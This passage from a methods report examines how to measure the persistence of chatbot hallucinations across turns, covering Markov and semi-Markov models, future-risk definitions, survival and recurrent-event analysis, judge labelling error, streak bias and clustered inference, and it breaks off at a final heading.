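The dwell time of a hidden state covers the whole time a conversation stays in that state, including any correct answers, so it can be several times the length of the visible error runs. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a long series of reading questions in one conversation, one per prompt, and fitted a model with three hidden states. The success rates in these states were 95%, 66% and 16%. A conversation in the worst state had a 0.9385 probability of staying there for the next question, which implies a mean stay of about 16 questions. About one answer in six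 was still correct in that state. A calculation from the published success rates and transition probabilities shows that visible error runs beginning there would average only about 5 questions.

However, the 16 questions shouldn't be taken as a measured duration. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues tested their model on later answers that it had not been fitted to. The version with three states made those answers, taken together, only about 1.24 times as probable (calculated from their log scores) as a version with one state, which has no dwell time. One state predicted best in two of the four combinations of model and subject they tried.

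The choice of model can also change the estimated duration. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* applied two hidden-state models to the same 57 consultations. The mean stay in an emotional state was 3.04 utterances with one model and 9.66 with the other, a "sticky" model designed to favour staying in the same state. Readers can't check either number by counting in the transcripts, as they can with runs of errors.

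Anyone with the program that computes Pendyala's risk states can reproduce them, but the program doesn't use error labels, so a risk state doesn't establish whether the answers in it are correct. The program also averages over the latest three and ten turns. One strange reply stays in the three-turn window for three turns, so the conversation may remain in a high-risk state after the replies have improved. Some of the dwell time could therefore come from the averaging rather than the chatbot's behavior.

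### When the chance of recovery changes

The formula 1/(1 − b) treats the chance of recovery as constant throughout a run, but it may vary. A user might notice the problem after two or three bad answers and correct the chatbot, which would make recovery more likely later in the run. Or users might tend to ask four questions about something like an obscure museum and then change the subject, which would make four-turn runs the most common and one-turn runs rare.

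Recovery can also become less likely as a run of errors continues. Simhi and colleagues found that an error was more likely after two errors in a row than after a clean turn followed by an error, and that even the third turn back had some effect. Earlier turns had a much smaller effect than the latest one, so the geometric distribution is a usable approximation for their data, but it will understate the number of long runs.

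Differences between conversations can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all error runs come from easy conversations in which b is 0.2, and half from hard ones in which b is 0.8. Within each conversation, the chance of recovery never changes. In the pooled data, 50% of runs end after the first error, but only 32% of those that reach a second error end there, and 24% of those that reach a third. These percentages fall because hard conversations account for a growing share of the runs that continue. The mean run length is 3.1 turns. A geometric distribution with that mean would put 3% of runs at ten turns or more, but the true share is nearly 7%.

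A Markov chain can fit other features of the data well and still get the distribution of run lengths wrong. For example, He and colleagues used a two-state chain to predict how often GPT-4.1-nano would be right after being told nine times to think again, and the prediction was off by only 0.38 percentage points. But that tests the share of correct answers at a given turn, and many different distributions of run length can produce the same share.

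A semi-Markov model drops the assumption of a constant chance of leaving a state. When the conversation enters a state, the model draws the length of the stay from a distribution that the analyst has chosen or estimated, then uses a separate table of probabilities to determine the next state. With only two states, clean and error, each always follows the other, so the model needs only one distribution for the lengths of error runs and one for clean runs. *Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (2026) lists several candidate distributions, including versions of the Poisson, which can put the most common length well above one, and a version that estimates the probability of each length separately. If every length distribution is geometric, the model is an ordinary Markov chain.

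The same change works for hidden states. Koslik (2024), in *Hidden semi-Markov models with inhomogeneous state dwell-time distributions*, points out that an ordinary hidden Markov model with fixed transition probabilities always implies geometric stays. The most likely stay is then one time step, which makes little sense for something like sleep. Building on earlier work, Koslik splits a state into copies. For a chatbot, "bad condition" would become "first bad turn", "second bad turn" and so on. All the copies produce errors at the same rate, but each has its own chance of recovery. The result is a larger Markov chain that can be fitted with the usual methods. In Koslik's version, the lengths of stay can also depend on outside conditions. Koslik used the time of day to study the movements of a muskox, and someone studying chatbots might use the topic.

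*Environmental Risk Assessment via Nonhomogeneous Hidden Semi-Markov Models with Penalized Vector Auto-Regression* (2025) directly models the chance of leaving a state as a function of how long the stay has lasted. If the coefficient for duration is zero, the lengths of stay follow a geometric distribution, so an analyst can test whether the extra complexity is worthwhile by testing that one coefficient.

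Such a test needs many long runs, which are scarce. With the values for Natural Questions, 100 conversations of 20 turns would contain about 420 error runs, but fewer than 30 would reach a tenth error, so an estimate of the chance of recovery at that point would be very rough.

*Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* warns that when the states are hidden and the true stays aren't geometric, the standard criteria for choosing a model tend to select too many states. The extra states play the same role as the copies in Koslik's method. An analyst could therefore find "mild", "moderate" and "severe" phases in conversations that have only one kind of bad stretch, with an unusual distribution of lengths.

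## How is the risk of a later error defined?

"Future risk" can mean several different quantities, depending on what the user needs to know. A user who has just corrected a wrong answer may care less about the current bad stretch than about later questions. If they plan to ask about train times three turns from now, they want to know whether that one answer will be wrong. If a booking depends on the next five answers, they want to know whether any of the five will be wrong. Someone about to start a conversation may want to know how many turns will pass before the first error, and someone who checks every answer may want to know how many errors to expect.

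In this table, t is a turn, h is the horizon in turns and Pr means probability.

| Quantity | Formula | User's question |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at exactly h turns | Pr(error at turn t + h, given the state at turn t) | Will the answer I need three turns from now be wrong? |
| Risk within h turns | Pr(at least one error in turns t + 1 to t + h, given the state at turn t) | Can I rely on all of the next five answers? |
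| First error | Hazard λ(t) = Pr(error at turn t, given none before); survival S(t) = (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(t)) | How far will I get before something goes wrong? |
| Repeated errors | Expected number in the next h turns = the sum of the risks at exactly 1, 2, …, h turns | How many wrong answers will I have to deal with? |

Suppose a chatbot makes an error in 30% of its replies, regardless of what came before. The risk at exactly five turns is 30%. The risk within five turns is 83%, because the probability of five correct replies in a row is 0.7⁵, or 17%. The hazard is 30% at every turn, and the expected number of errors in five turns is 1.5.

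It isn't always clear whether a study measured errors at any turn within the horizon or only at its last turn. Pendyala describes the outcome as a failure within the horizon, but the notation, Y with the subscript t + h, would normally mean a failure at exactly turn t + h. The published risks mostly rise as the horizon gets longer, which fits the written description because a longer window can only add opportunities for an error.

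### Ranking the states

All of these risks can depend on the conversation's current state. Here, risk(z, h) is the probability of at least one error within h turns after a turn in risk state z. An analyst estimates it as the share of turns in state z that were followed by an error within h turns. The high-to-low risk ratio is risk(high, h) divided by risk(low, h). If errors follow within three turns for 60% of high-risk turns and 30% of low-risk turns, the three-turn ratio is 2.

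Ordered future risk is a condition on all the states:

risk(high, h) ≥ risk(intermediate, h) ≥ risk(low, h)

Mathematicians call this relation monotone because the risk never falls as the state gets worse. "Ordered" refers to the ranking of the states, not the sequence of turns. The condition can hold even if a conversation jumps directly between low and high at every turn.

The ratio and the ordering can give different results. If the risks for low, intermediate and high are 30%, 70% and 60%, the ratio is 2 but the states are out of order. If the risks are 50%, 50% and 51%, the states are in order, but the differences are too small to be useful for a warning. Readers therefore need all three risks. The right order at a single horizon is also fairly weak evidence that the states are related to errors, because three estimated risks would fall in that order by chance about one time in six.

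The same definition works with just two states, clean and error. At a horizon of one turn, ordered future risk then means that b is at least as high as a, so positive persistence is a special case.

At longer horizons, whether the risk is higher after an error or after a clean turn can depend on how the analyst defines risk. A chain with the values from the scattered conversation, where a is 4/7 and b is 0, never produces two errors in a row. The risk of an error exactly two turns later is 57% after an error and 24% after a clean turn. But the risk of at least one error within two turns is 57% after an error and 82% after a clean turn.

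### From one turn to several

In a two-state Markov chain, a and b determine the risk at every horizon. Let r be the chance of an error some number of turns after an error. One turn later, the chance is rb + (1 − r)a, which equals a + (b − a)r. The long-run error rate p stays the same from turn to turn, so p = a + (b − a)p. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between the risk and p shrinks by a factor of b − a at each turn. The gap starts at 1 − p, because the starting turn certainly contains an error. Exactly h turns after an error, the risk is therefore

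p + (1 − p)(b − a)ʰ

After a clean turn, the gap starts at −p, and the risk is p − p(b − a)ʰ.

The risk within h turns is the probability of at least one error in the next h turns. Starting from a clean turn, the chatbot avoids an error only if it stays clean h times in a row, so the risk is 1 − (1 − a)ʰ. Starting from an error, it has to recover on the next turn and then stay clean h − 1 times to avoid another error, so the risk is 1 − (1 − b)(1 − a)ʰ⁻¹.

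The next table applies these formulas to the TriviaQA conversations in the study by Simhi and colleagues, where b was 0.44 and a was 0.32. The other values are calculated from those two figures and are not results of the study.

| Horizon | Exactly h turns after a clean turn | Exactly h turns after an error | Within h turns after a clean turn | Within h turns after an error | Ratio of the within-horizon risks |
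|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 44.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% | 1.38 |
| 2 | 35.8% | 37.3% | 53.8% | 61.9% | 1.15 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 36.5% | 68.6% | 74.1% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 36.4% | 36.4% | 85.5% | 88.0% | 1.03 |
| 10 | 36.4% | 36.4% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 1.00 |

The risks of an error exactly h turns later converge because the effect of the starting turn fades. The risks of an error within h turns converge mostly because they approach 100%, since nearly every stretch of ten turns contains an error, whatever came before it.

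The user who started from an error is still less likely to get through the whole horizon without another one. At every horizon, their chance of doing so is (1 − b)/(1 − a), or 0.82, times that of a user who started from a clean turn. But at ten turns the chance is only 1.7% after an error and 2.1% after a clean turn, so the difference has little practical importance.

The expected number of errors over the next ten turns hardly differs either, at 3.72 after an error and 3.59 after a clean turn. The gap never exceeds (b − a)/(1 − (b − a)), or about 0.14 errors, however long the conversation continues.

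Meteorologists have long used the same chain for rain, with a as the chance of rain after a dry day and b as the chance after a wet one. *The weather generation game* (Wilks and Wilby, 1999), a review of statistical weather models, traces this use to a 1962 study of Tel Aviv and gives an approximation for how much the number of rainy days varies between long periods. Persistence multiplies the variance of that number by (1 + (b − a))/(1 − (b − a)), compared with independent days at the same rate. With the TriviaQA values, the factor is about 1.27. Long conversations would have the same average number of errors as if errors were independent, but somewhat more conversations would have unusually many or few.

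### When the ratio stays high

With the TriviaQA values, a two-state chain can't produce a within-horizon ratio well above 1 at ten turns. A ratio of 1.4 would have to come from something other than dependence on the latest turn.

(This argument depends on errors being common. If a is 1% and b is 5%, the ratio is 5 at one turn and still 1.38 at ten, because most ten-turn stretches have no errors and the risks are nowhere near 100%. A fair test is to calculate the ratio that a and b imply at each horizon and compare it with the observed one.)

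One possible explanation is that turns before the latest one still affect the risk. Rain can behave this way too. According to Wilks and Wilby, the simple chain produces too few long dry spells in some climates, and researchers have responded with chains that use the previous two or more days. Each extra day doubles the number of probabilities to estimate. Choosing how many days to include is also hard. Two research teams applied different statistical criteria to the Tel Aviv data, and one concluded that the chain needed two days while the other found one adequate. Most chatbot conversations are far shorter than a rainfall record, so a similar dispute seems likely for them.

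The other explanation is that some conversations are more error-prone than others from start to finish. In the earlier example, one conversation in ten had random errors in half its replies, the other nine had none, and the ratio b/a was 19. The risk ratio is also 19 at ten turns and at a hundred, whether it counts errors exactly h turns later or any error within h turns. This is because errors occur only in the error-prone conversations, and after a clean turn the chance of being in one is only about 5%.

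This problem also occurs in research on AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps, often with software tools. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) discusses attempts to predict which runs will fail. Researchers often score such predictions by pairing a failed run with a successful one and checking which received the higher risk score. In the pooled data it cites, almost every pair came from two different tasks. When runs of the same task were compared, predictions made early in a run were hardly better than chance, because the risk scores had mostly picked out hard tasks.

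A warning system can still use a ratio that stays high over many turns to identify bad conversations early. But the ratio doesn't show that a conversation has entered a bad phase that it might later leave.

### The first error

Hazard and survival describe how long a conversation lasts before anything goes wrong. In the best-known special case, the hazard is constant. If each step is correct with probability p (here the success rate, not the error rate), the chance that N steps are all correct is p to the power N. Wang and colleagues note that with 99% reliability per step, this chance falls below 50% at 69 steps. They treat this calculation only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and steps depend on each other.

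Survival also gives the risk for a conversation already under way. If there has been no error by turn t, the chance of one within the next h turns is 1 − S(t + h)/S(t). Li and colleagues use this formula with h = 2 to trigger warnings.

The hazard at turn t is an average over all conversations that have had no error so far, and the makeup of that group changes over time, as it does with runs of errors. Suppose half of all conversations have a 10% chance of an error at every turn and the other half have a 50% chance. The hazard is 30% at the first turn, 24% at the second and 19% at the third. It falls because the error-prone conversations tend to leave the group sooner, even though the chatbot isn't improving.

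Data on first errors can't measure persistence. In a two-state chain that starts with a clean turn, every turn before the first error is clean, so the hazard is always a and doesn't depend on b. Two chatbots with an a of 10%, one with a b of 10% and the other with a b of 90%, would have identical survival curves after a clean turn, but in the long run the first would make errors in 10% of its replies and the second in 50%.

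First-event analysis is better suited to events that end the process. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which children can eat one treat now or wait for a larger reward. At each of 20 steps, a language model either waited or "ate the marshmallow", which ended the run. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, about one in six ended early. These events were lapses in patience, not factual errors, but the method would also work for hallucinations.

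Bogdanov and colleagues estimated the hazard with a logistic regression on individual steps. The regression gives each step its own baseline, then adjusts the odds of giving in for the model and the experimental conditions, such as whether the agent was playing a child. They also reported a restricted mean survival time of 16.5 steps out of 20. This is the average number of steps survived up to a fixed limit, and unlike a median, it can be calculated even if most runs never fail.

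The event can also be defined by setting a threshold on a graded score. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which concerns safety training for models that handle images as well as text, uses a safety score from −3 to 3 for each turn and defines failure as the first score below 2. The choice of threshold affects which turn counts as the first failure, so the study repeats the analysis with several thresholds. An analyst who counts only serious hallucinations would also have to choose a threshold for severity.

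Recovering from errors can lower the risk of even an irreversible failure. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state chain in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of permanent failure. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovery at each step, about 60% do. (These probabilities don't come from data.) For a chatbot, permanent failure might be the moment when a user acts on a false answer and can't undo the action.

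### Conversations that end before the horizon

The formulas so far assume that there are h later turns to look at, but conversations often end sooner. One of Pendyala's test sets has 616 turns in 84 conversations, an average of 7.3 turns each, while the study uses horizons of up to 20 turns. In a conversation of average length, the risk "within 20 turns" is therefore the risk before the conversation ends.

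This censoring also affects dwell time, but here it can distort a comparison between states. Suppose the chance of an error is 30% at every turn, whatever the risk state. Suppose also that high-risk turns come early, with six turns left, and low-risk turns come late, with two left. An error will then follow 88% of high-risk turns but only 51% of low-risk turns. The risk ratio is 1.73, entirely because of unequal follow-up.

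The Kaplan-Meier method, which handled unfinished runs, also solves much of this problem. At each number of turns after the starting point, it counts only the cases that the analyst is still following and that have had no error yet, called the risk set. Here is an invented example with 100 starting turns in the same risk state.

| Turns later | Cases in the risk set | First error at this turn | Conversations that then end without an error |
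|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 6 | – |

The hazard is 30% in each row, so the estimated risk within three turns is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Treating the 38 conversations that ended early as error-free would give 48%. Leaving those 38 out but keeping all the errors would give 77%, because a short conversation would then count only if it had an error. An analyst could instead use only starting turns with at least three turns after them, whether or not those turns contain an error. This avoids both mistakes, but it discards data and describes only conversations that lasted long enough.

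In *Survival prediction models*, a tutorial for medical researchers, Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022) show how to organise data for this kind of estimate. They give each patient one row for every time interval the patient is still at risk, marked 1 if the event happens in that interval and 0 if not. Any method that predicts yes-or-no outcomes can then estimate the hazard, from logistic regression to a neural network. Researchers have to choose the intervals for patients, but a conversation is already divided into turns. If its first error is at turn 4, it contributes the rows 0, 0, 0 and 1. If it ends after six turns without an error, it contributes six 0s, and the analyst makes no assumption about a seventh turn.

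As with dwell time, the estimate can be wrong if users leave for reasons related to what would have happened next. The method that Suresh and colleagues describe requires leaving to be independent of later outcomes only among cases with the same recorded characteristics. Users can therefore leave high-risk conversations more often than low-risk ones without biasing the estimate, as long as the analyst estimates each risk state separately. But a user who leaves because the last answer looked suspicious has probably noticed something that the risk state does not capture.

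### Errors that happen more than once

Most conversations continue after an error, so errors can recur, as relapses and infections do in patients. Medical statisticians have developed several models for such recurrent events. One sample patient in *Alternative statistical methods for estimating efficacy of interferon beta-1b for multiple sclerosis* had events on days 51, 185 and 413, and observation ended on day 692. A model of the first event uses only the first 51 days and leaves out the other 641. According to *Empirical study of correlated survival times for recurrent events*, researchers sometimes leave out the later data because one person's events are correlated, which violates the assumptions of the standard model.

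That standard model is the Cox model, which multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor that depends on each person's circumstances. The main recurrent-event models extend it and differ in how they explain why one person's events are related.

The Andersen-Gill model returns people to the risk set after each event. *Random survival forests for the analysis of recurrent events for right-censored data* explains that the model treats repeated events as independent once it includes the right observed variables, which may change over time. For chatbot conversations, these variables could include the topic and whether the previous turn had an error. The Andersen-Gill model was the most common choice in the *Systematic review of methods used in prediction models with recurrent event data*, where 152 of 301 papers used it.

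The Prentice-Williams-Peterson model gives each successive event its own baseline hazard, so a second error can have a different hazard from a first. Only conversations that have already had an error can have a second one, so a higher hazard for second errors doesn't by itself show that errors lead to more errors. In the example with one bad conversation in ten, the hazard of a first error is 5% at the first turn and the hazard of a second error is 50%, and the difference comes entirely from which conversations remain in the comparison.

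Frailty models account for those differences by giving each person an unobserved multiplier, called a frailty, that raises or lowers the hazard throughout. In the systematic review, 116 papers used these models. For chatbots, each conversation would have its own multiplier. An analyst could add an indicator for an error at the previous turn to estimate how much persistence remains after allowing for some conversations being worse from the start. But seven turns provide little information about a conversation's frailty, so the estimates would depend heavily on the assumed distribution of frailties across conversations.

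These models mostly measure time in days, and two events rarely happen at once. Chatbot errors often occur in consecutive turns, so the simplest equivalent is probably a logistic regression with one row per turn, including the turns after an error. It would use the previous turn's label as a predictor and give each conversation its own baseline.

The choice of model can change the result. *Modelling recurrent events* applied several models to repeated malaria episodes in the same patients and obtained different results. It also had to exclude the periods when patients were under treatment, because a treated patient was not at risk of a new episode. Conversations have similar gaps. A reply that only asks the user to clarify a question makes no factual claim, so it can't contain a hallucination. If an analyst leaves such replies in the risk set, a chatbot that asks many questions will seem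 to have a lower hazard, even if its factual answers are no more reliable.

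## What can go wrong when the measures are estimated?

The formulas for all three measures start from a row of 0s and 1s and treat every label as correct. In practice, labels contain mistakes, and conversations are short and vary in length. These problems can make hallucinations look more or less persistent than they are.

### Labelling mistakes that are independent

Two numbers describe a labeller's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of turns with errors that the labeller marks as errors, and specificity is the share of clean turns that it marks as clean. If the true error rate is p, the measured rate is

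(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p + (1 − specificity)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this classical formula to language models used as judges. J, the factor in front of p, measures how much the probability of a label of 1 rises when a turn really contains an error. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses.

Persistence depends on the covariance of errors in neighbouring turns, which is how much more often both turns contain errors than they would if errors were independent. Each label preserves a fraction J of the real difference between turns with errors and turns without, so if the labeller's mistakes on the two turns are independent, the measured covariance is J² times the true one.

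Suppose the error rate is 0.36 and the true lag-one correlation is 0.12, as in the TriviaQA conversations, and a labeller has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. J is then 0.80. The true covariance is 0.12 × 0.36 × 0.64, or 0.0276, and the measured covariance is J² times that, or 0.0177. The measured error rate is 0.338, so the variance of a label is 0.338 × 0.662, or 0.224. Dividing the measured covariance by this variance gives a measured correlation of 0.08. The labeller is right about 91% of the time, but its errors reduce the measured correlation by a third. The error rate doesn't reveal the problem, because it only changes from 36% to 34%.

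Dwell time can be distorted more, because one missed error splits a run in two. If the refusal labels of Simhi and colleagues were perfect and this labeller replaced them, the measured mean run length would fall from 10 turns to 4.2. Over long horizons, false alarms inflate future risk. With a specificity of 0.95, ten clean turns have a 40% chance of containing at least one false alarm, which raises the estimated risk for every state and moves the ratios between these risks towards 1.

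An analyst who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the rate by solving the formula for p, and the covariance by dividing it by J². *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction for the rate, with a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this correction can amplify bias when J is small and the judge's accuracy differs between the calibration data and the data of interest, for example because the judge is better at spotting one chatbot's errors than another's. The problem is worse for the covariance because it is divided by J² instead of J.

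### How reliable are the judges?

Judges do well on short, separate answers. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini's labels matched 95.3% of the human labels on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which concerns invented software packages and functions, a judge found 93% of the hallucinations that people had labelled, and 89% of the replies it flagged were hallucinations.

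Long answers with citations are harder to judge. Fan and colleagues found that their HalluHard judge agreed with people on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two human annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. Many of the disagreements were about how strict to be, such as whether a source has to use a claim's exact terms or only express the same idea.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) tested judges on 400 real dialogues of two turns each. People had labelled 31.4% of the 800 replies as hallucinated, under a broad definition that includes replies that don't address the request. The best of six open models found 65% of these replies, and 63% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply a specificity of about 0.83 and a J of 0.47. With such a judge, the correlation in the earlier example would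 shrink from 0.12 to 0.028, and detecting it would take about 5,000 transitions instead of about 270. This is probably a pessimistic case, because the judges had no web search and stronger models now exist.

The human labels are uncertain too. Ren and colleagues' three annotators reached a kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had two people re-examine disputed labels in two datasets of summaries. The models' measured accuracy rose after they replaced the labels they thought were wrong, so some apparent judge errors are actually errors in the reference labels.

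*DialFork* tests the timing of errors more directly. Its judge and its human annotators each marked the turn where a chatbot first departed from the procedure. On 25 conversations not used to choose the judge, agreement was 0.82 between the judge and a person and 0.89 between two people, where 1 is perfect. This is encouraging for analyses of the first error, but it doesn't show how well a judge labels later turns.

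### When one label affects the next

Labelling mistakes can also come in runs, which can make hallucinations look more persistent than they are. The HalluHard judge once rejected a citation of a real physics article because the citation gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. A chatbot that repeated this citation in three consecutive replies could get three 1s, even if the judge assessed each reply separately.

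*Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (2025) describes a similar problem in recordings of young children. If software mistakes some adult speech for child speech, the measured amounts of adult and child speech can be correlated even when the true amounts are not.

A judge that reads the whole transcript adds another source of dependence. Pendyala showed Gemini the full conversation with the target turn marked. The context helps Gemini recognise contradictions, but an obvious error in one reply could also make it more likely to flag the next. The transcript also includes later turns, so a user's complaint at turn 6 could influence the label for turn 5.

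A small bias of this kind is enough. Suppose errors are independent and occur in 30% of turns. A judge catches all of them, but also flags 20% of clean turns when it has flagged the turn before. The measured a is 0.30 and the measured b is 0.44, so the correlation is 0.14 when the true one is zero. That is more than Simhi and colleagues found in their trivia conversations. (Their string matching doesn't have this problem.)

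*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a judge's earlier answers affect its later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, with each question asked either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and their answers. Adding this history changed the model's most common answer in 15.3% of comparisons. The average shift was more than twice as large on items where the model had been very unsure, and 5 earlier questions had about as much effect as 50.

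Temkit interprets this as models conforming to their earlier answers, which would inflate persistence. But in a closer test of two small models, even a history of mostly "no" answers made "yes" more likely. There is therefore better evidence that earlier answers affect later ones than there is for the direction of the effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that an old score can also reach a judge indirectly, such as through a tag attached to a revised text.

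Human annotators' scores can also depend on the texts they have just read. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator noticed that they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective ones. A similar contrast effect in hallucination ratings would make errors seem less persistent than they are.

These explanations are hard to separate in the dialogues of Ren and colleagues. Hallucinations occurred in 163 dialogues and 251 replies, so 88 dialogues had them in both replies. If hallucinations in the two replies were independent, about 39 would. Assuming both replies had the same error rate, the lag-one correlation would be about 0.56 (calculated for this report, not by Ren and colleagues). Differences between the dialogues, which came from 25 models and many topics, could explain much of this correlation. But the annotators also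 labelled both replies in a dialogue, so their first label may have influenced their second.

The simplest remedy is to judge each turn in a fresh context, as Temkit recommends, with only as much of the earlier conversation as the judge needs. Giving judges less context may do little harm to their performance. When Ren and colleagues added the first exchange to help judges assess the second, overall performance improved slightly for one model and fell for the other five. Majority votes among judges didn't beat the best single judge, apparently because the models made many of the same mistakes.

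Analysts should also have people check consecutive turns. In Pendyala's ten samples of 25 random turns, reviewers accepted an average of 24 labels per sample. This suggests the labels are accurate overall, but randomly chosen turns can't show whether the mistakes come in runs.

### The streak bias of short conversations

A natural way to estimate b is to calculate, for each conversation, the share of turns right after an error that are also errors, and then average these shares. Even with perfect labels, Miller and Sanjurjo's (2018) proof in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* shows that this average is expected to be too low if turns are independent.

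Their simplest example is three flips of a fair coin. This corresponds to a three-turn chatbot conversation in which each turn has an even chance of an error. All eight sequences are equally likely.

| Conversation | Turns that follow an error | Errors among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | – | – |
| 001 | 0 | – | – |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
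| 110 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 111 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The average of the six shares is 5/12, or 42%, although the chance of an error is always 50%. The average is lower because each conversation counts once, even though conversations with many errors in a row contain more turns that follow an error. The two errors that follow another error in 111 therefore have no more weight than the single one in 011.

If turns are independent, the true value of b − a is zero, but the average estimate within conversations of n turns is −1/(n − 1), whatever the error rate. This bias is −0.17 for seven turns and −0.05 for 20. In conversations of seven turns, it would be enough to hide a true correlation of 0.12.

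Miller and Sanjurjo's main subject was basketball. A famous 1985 study had concluded that players don't have streaks of successful shots, and many researchers came to see the "hot hand" as an illusion. The study had used the biased average, and after correcting it, Miller and Sanjurjo found significant evidence of streaks in the same data. The bias grows with the length of the streak. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is only about 35%. Estimates of the chance of recovery after several errors therefore need special care.

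Pooling the transitions removes most of the bias. In the table, 4 of the 8 turns that follow an error also contain an error, which gives the correct 50%. The small bias that remains disappears as more conversations are added.

Pooling transitions across conversations gives long conversations more weight. One conversation of 40 turns contributes 39 transitions, as many as 13 conversations of four turns. If people talk longest to a chatbot that is working well, the pooled result mostly describes those conversations. Pooling also mixes differences between conversations into the estimate. A separate baseline for each conversation would account for these differences, but Miller and Sanjurjo note that such baselines make a closely related bias worse when the series are short.

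Shuffling turns within each conversation avoids the dilemma, because the shuffled versions have the same bias as the original. With 4 errors in 12 turns, the average b over all arrangements is 3/11, or 27%. The right baseline for the clustered conversation's b of 75% is therefore 27%, not its error rate of 33%.

### Many turns, few conversations

Failures followed Pendyala's high-risk and low-risk turns at different rates, and the p-values for this difference came from Fisher's exact test. The test assumes that each turn is an independent observation, but turns from the same conversation share a user and often a topic or a misunderstanding.

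Future risk has the added problem that its windows overlap. With a horizon of three turns, the window after turn 5 covers turns 6 to 8, and the window after turn 6 covers turns 7 to 9. A single error at turn 8 makes turns 5, 6 and 7 all count as "followed by an error", so it enters the test as three pieces of evidence.

The design effect estimates how much information is lost because of the dependence. It is 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of observations per group and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the correlation between two observations from the same group. Temkit had 8,387 observations of only 63 test items, with an ICC of 0.066. The design effect was nearly 10, so the observations held about as much information as 870 independent ones.

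Pendyala's test set has 616 turns from 84 conversations. If the ICC were 0.3, which is a guess, those turns would give about as much information about the failure rate as 210 independent turns. A comparison of risk states would lose a similar amount of information if most conversations stay in one state, and less if each conversation visits all of them. In the first case, correcting for the correlation within conversations would raise a p-value of 0.01 to about 0.13.

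A common solution is to resample whole conversations, a method called a clustered bootstrap. A program draws 84 conversations at random from the original 84, allowing repeats and keeping every turn in order. It calculates the measure, repeats the process a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Using this method can change a conclusion. In Temkit's content moderation data, the ordinary test was significant, but the interval from resampling items just included zero. *MedMMV* (2025), a study of medical reasoning, used 5,000 resamples of whole questions to estimate how hallucination risk depends on earlier instability. Resampling needs a reasonable number of conversations, and it doesn't correct label error or streak bias.

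An alternative is to use generalised estimating equations (GEE), which fit a regression to all the turns but calculate its uncertainty from how far whole conversations deviate from the fit. The analyst chooses a working pattern for how turns within a conversation are correlated. Pendyala assumed that any two turns are equally correlated, however far apart. This is an odd choice for errors that persist, but with enough conversations the standard errors usually remain valid even if the pattern is wrong.

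In this re-analysis, a feature of the instability signal called "burst" still predicted failure at the main horizon of three turns (p = 0.012). This result supports the signal but doesn't test the difference between risk states. The calculation also failed at horizons of 10, 15 and 17 turns. This matters because the preprint describes the evidence for ordered risk as clearest at moderate and longer horizons.

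### Long replies and short replies

A reply with more claims has more chances to contain an error and be scored 1. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others, a reply with two claims has a 6% chance of containing an error and a reply with 20 claims has a 46% chance.

The effect of reply length can therefore be mistaken for persistence. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies have two claims and half have 20, and that nine times in ten the next reply is as long as the last, perhaps because a user who wants detail keeps asking for it. A reply then has a 38% chance of containing an error if the previous reply had one, and a 22% chance if it didn't. The lag-one correlation is 0.16, even though no claim affects another.

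The choice of unit also changes the error rate. Huang and colleagues found that Grok-4.7 broke their design code in 13.8% of individual checks, but broke at least one rule in 32.2% of its replies to opening messages. It broke at least one rule in 39% of longer conversations, partly because each check covered several replies.

Fan and colleagues mostly count individual claims, checking up to five randomly chosen claims per reply, which stops long replies from dominating the result. For code they label whole replies, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same reply. On research questions, around 30% of the claims made by Claude Opus 4.5 with web search were false. If those claims were independent, about 83% of replies with five claims would contain at least one false one. Labelling a turn 1 whenever it contains a false claim would then produce mostly 1s, which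 would give little information about order.

Labelling a turn from five sampled claims would also be unreliable for long replies. If one of 20 claims is false, a random sample of five has a 25% chance of including it. Checking the first five would probably be worse, since *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that hallucinations become more common towards the end of a reply.

An analyst can instead correlate the share of false claims in each turn with the share in the next, or keep the 0s and 1s but compare turns with similar numbers of claims. Both methods require a count of claims per turn, which is worth recording even if the study only needs turn labels.

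### What a sound report would state

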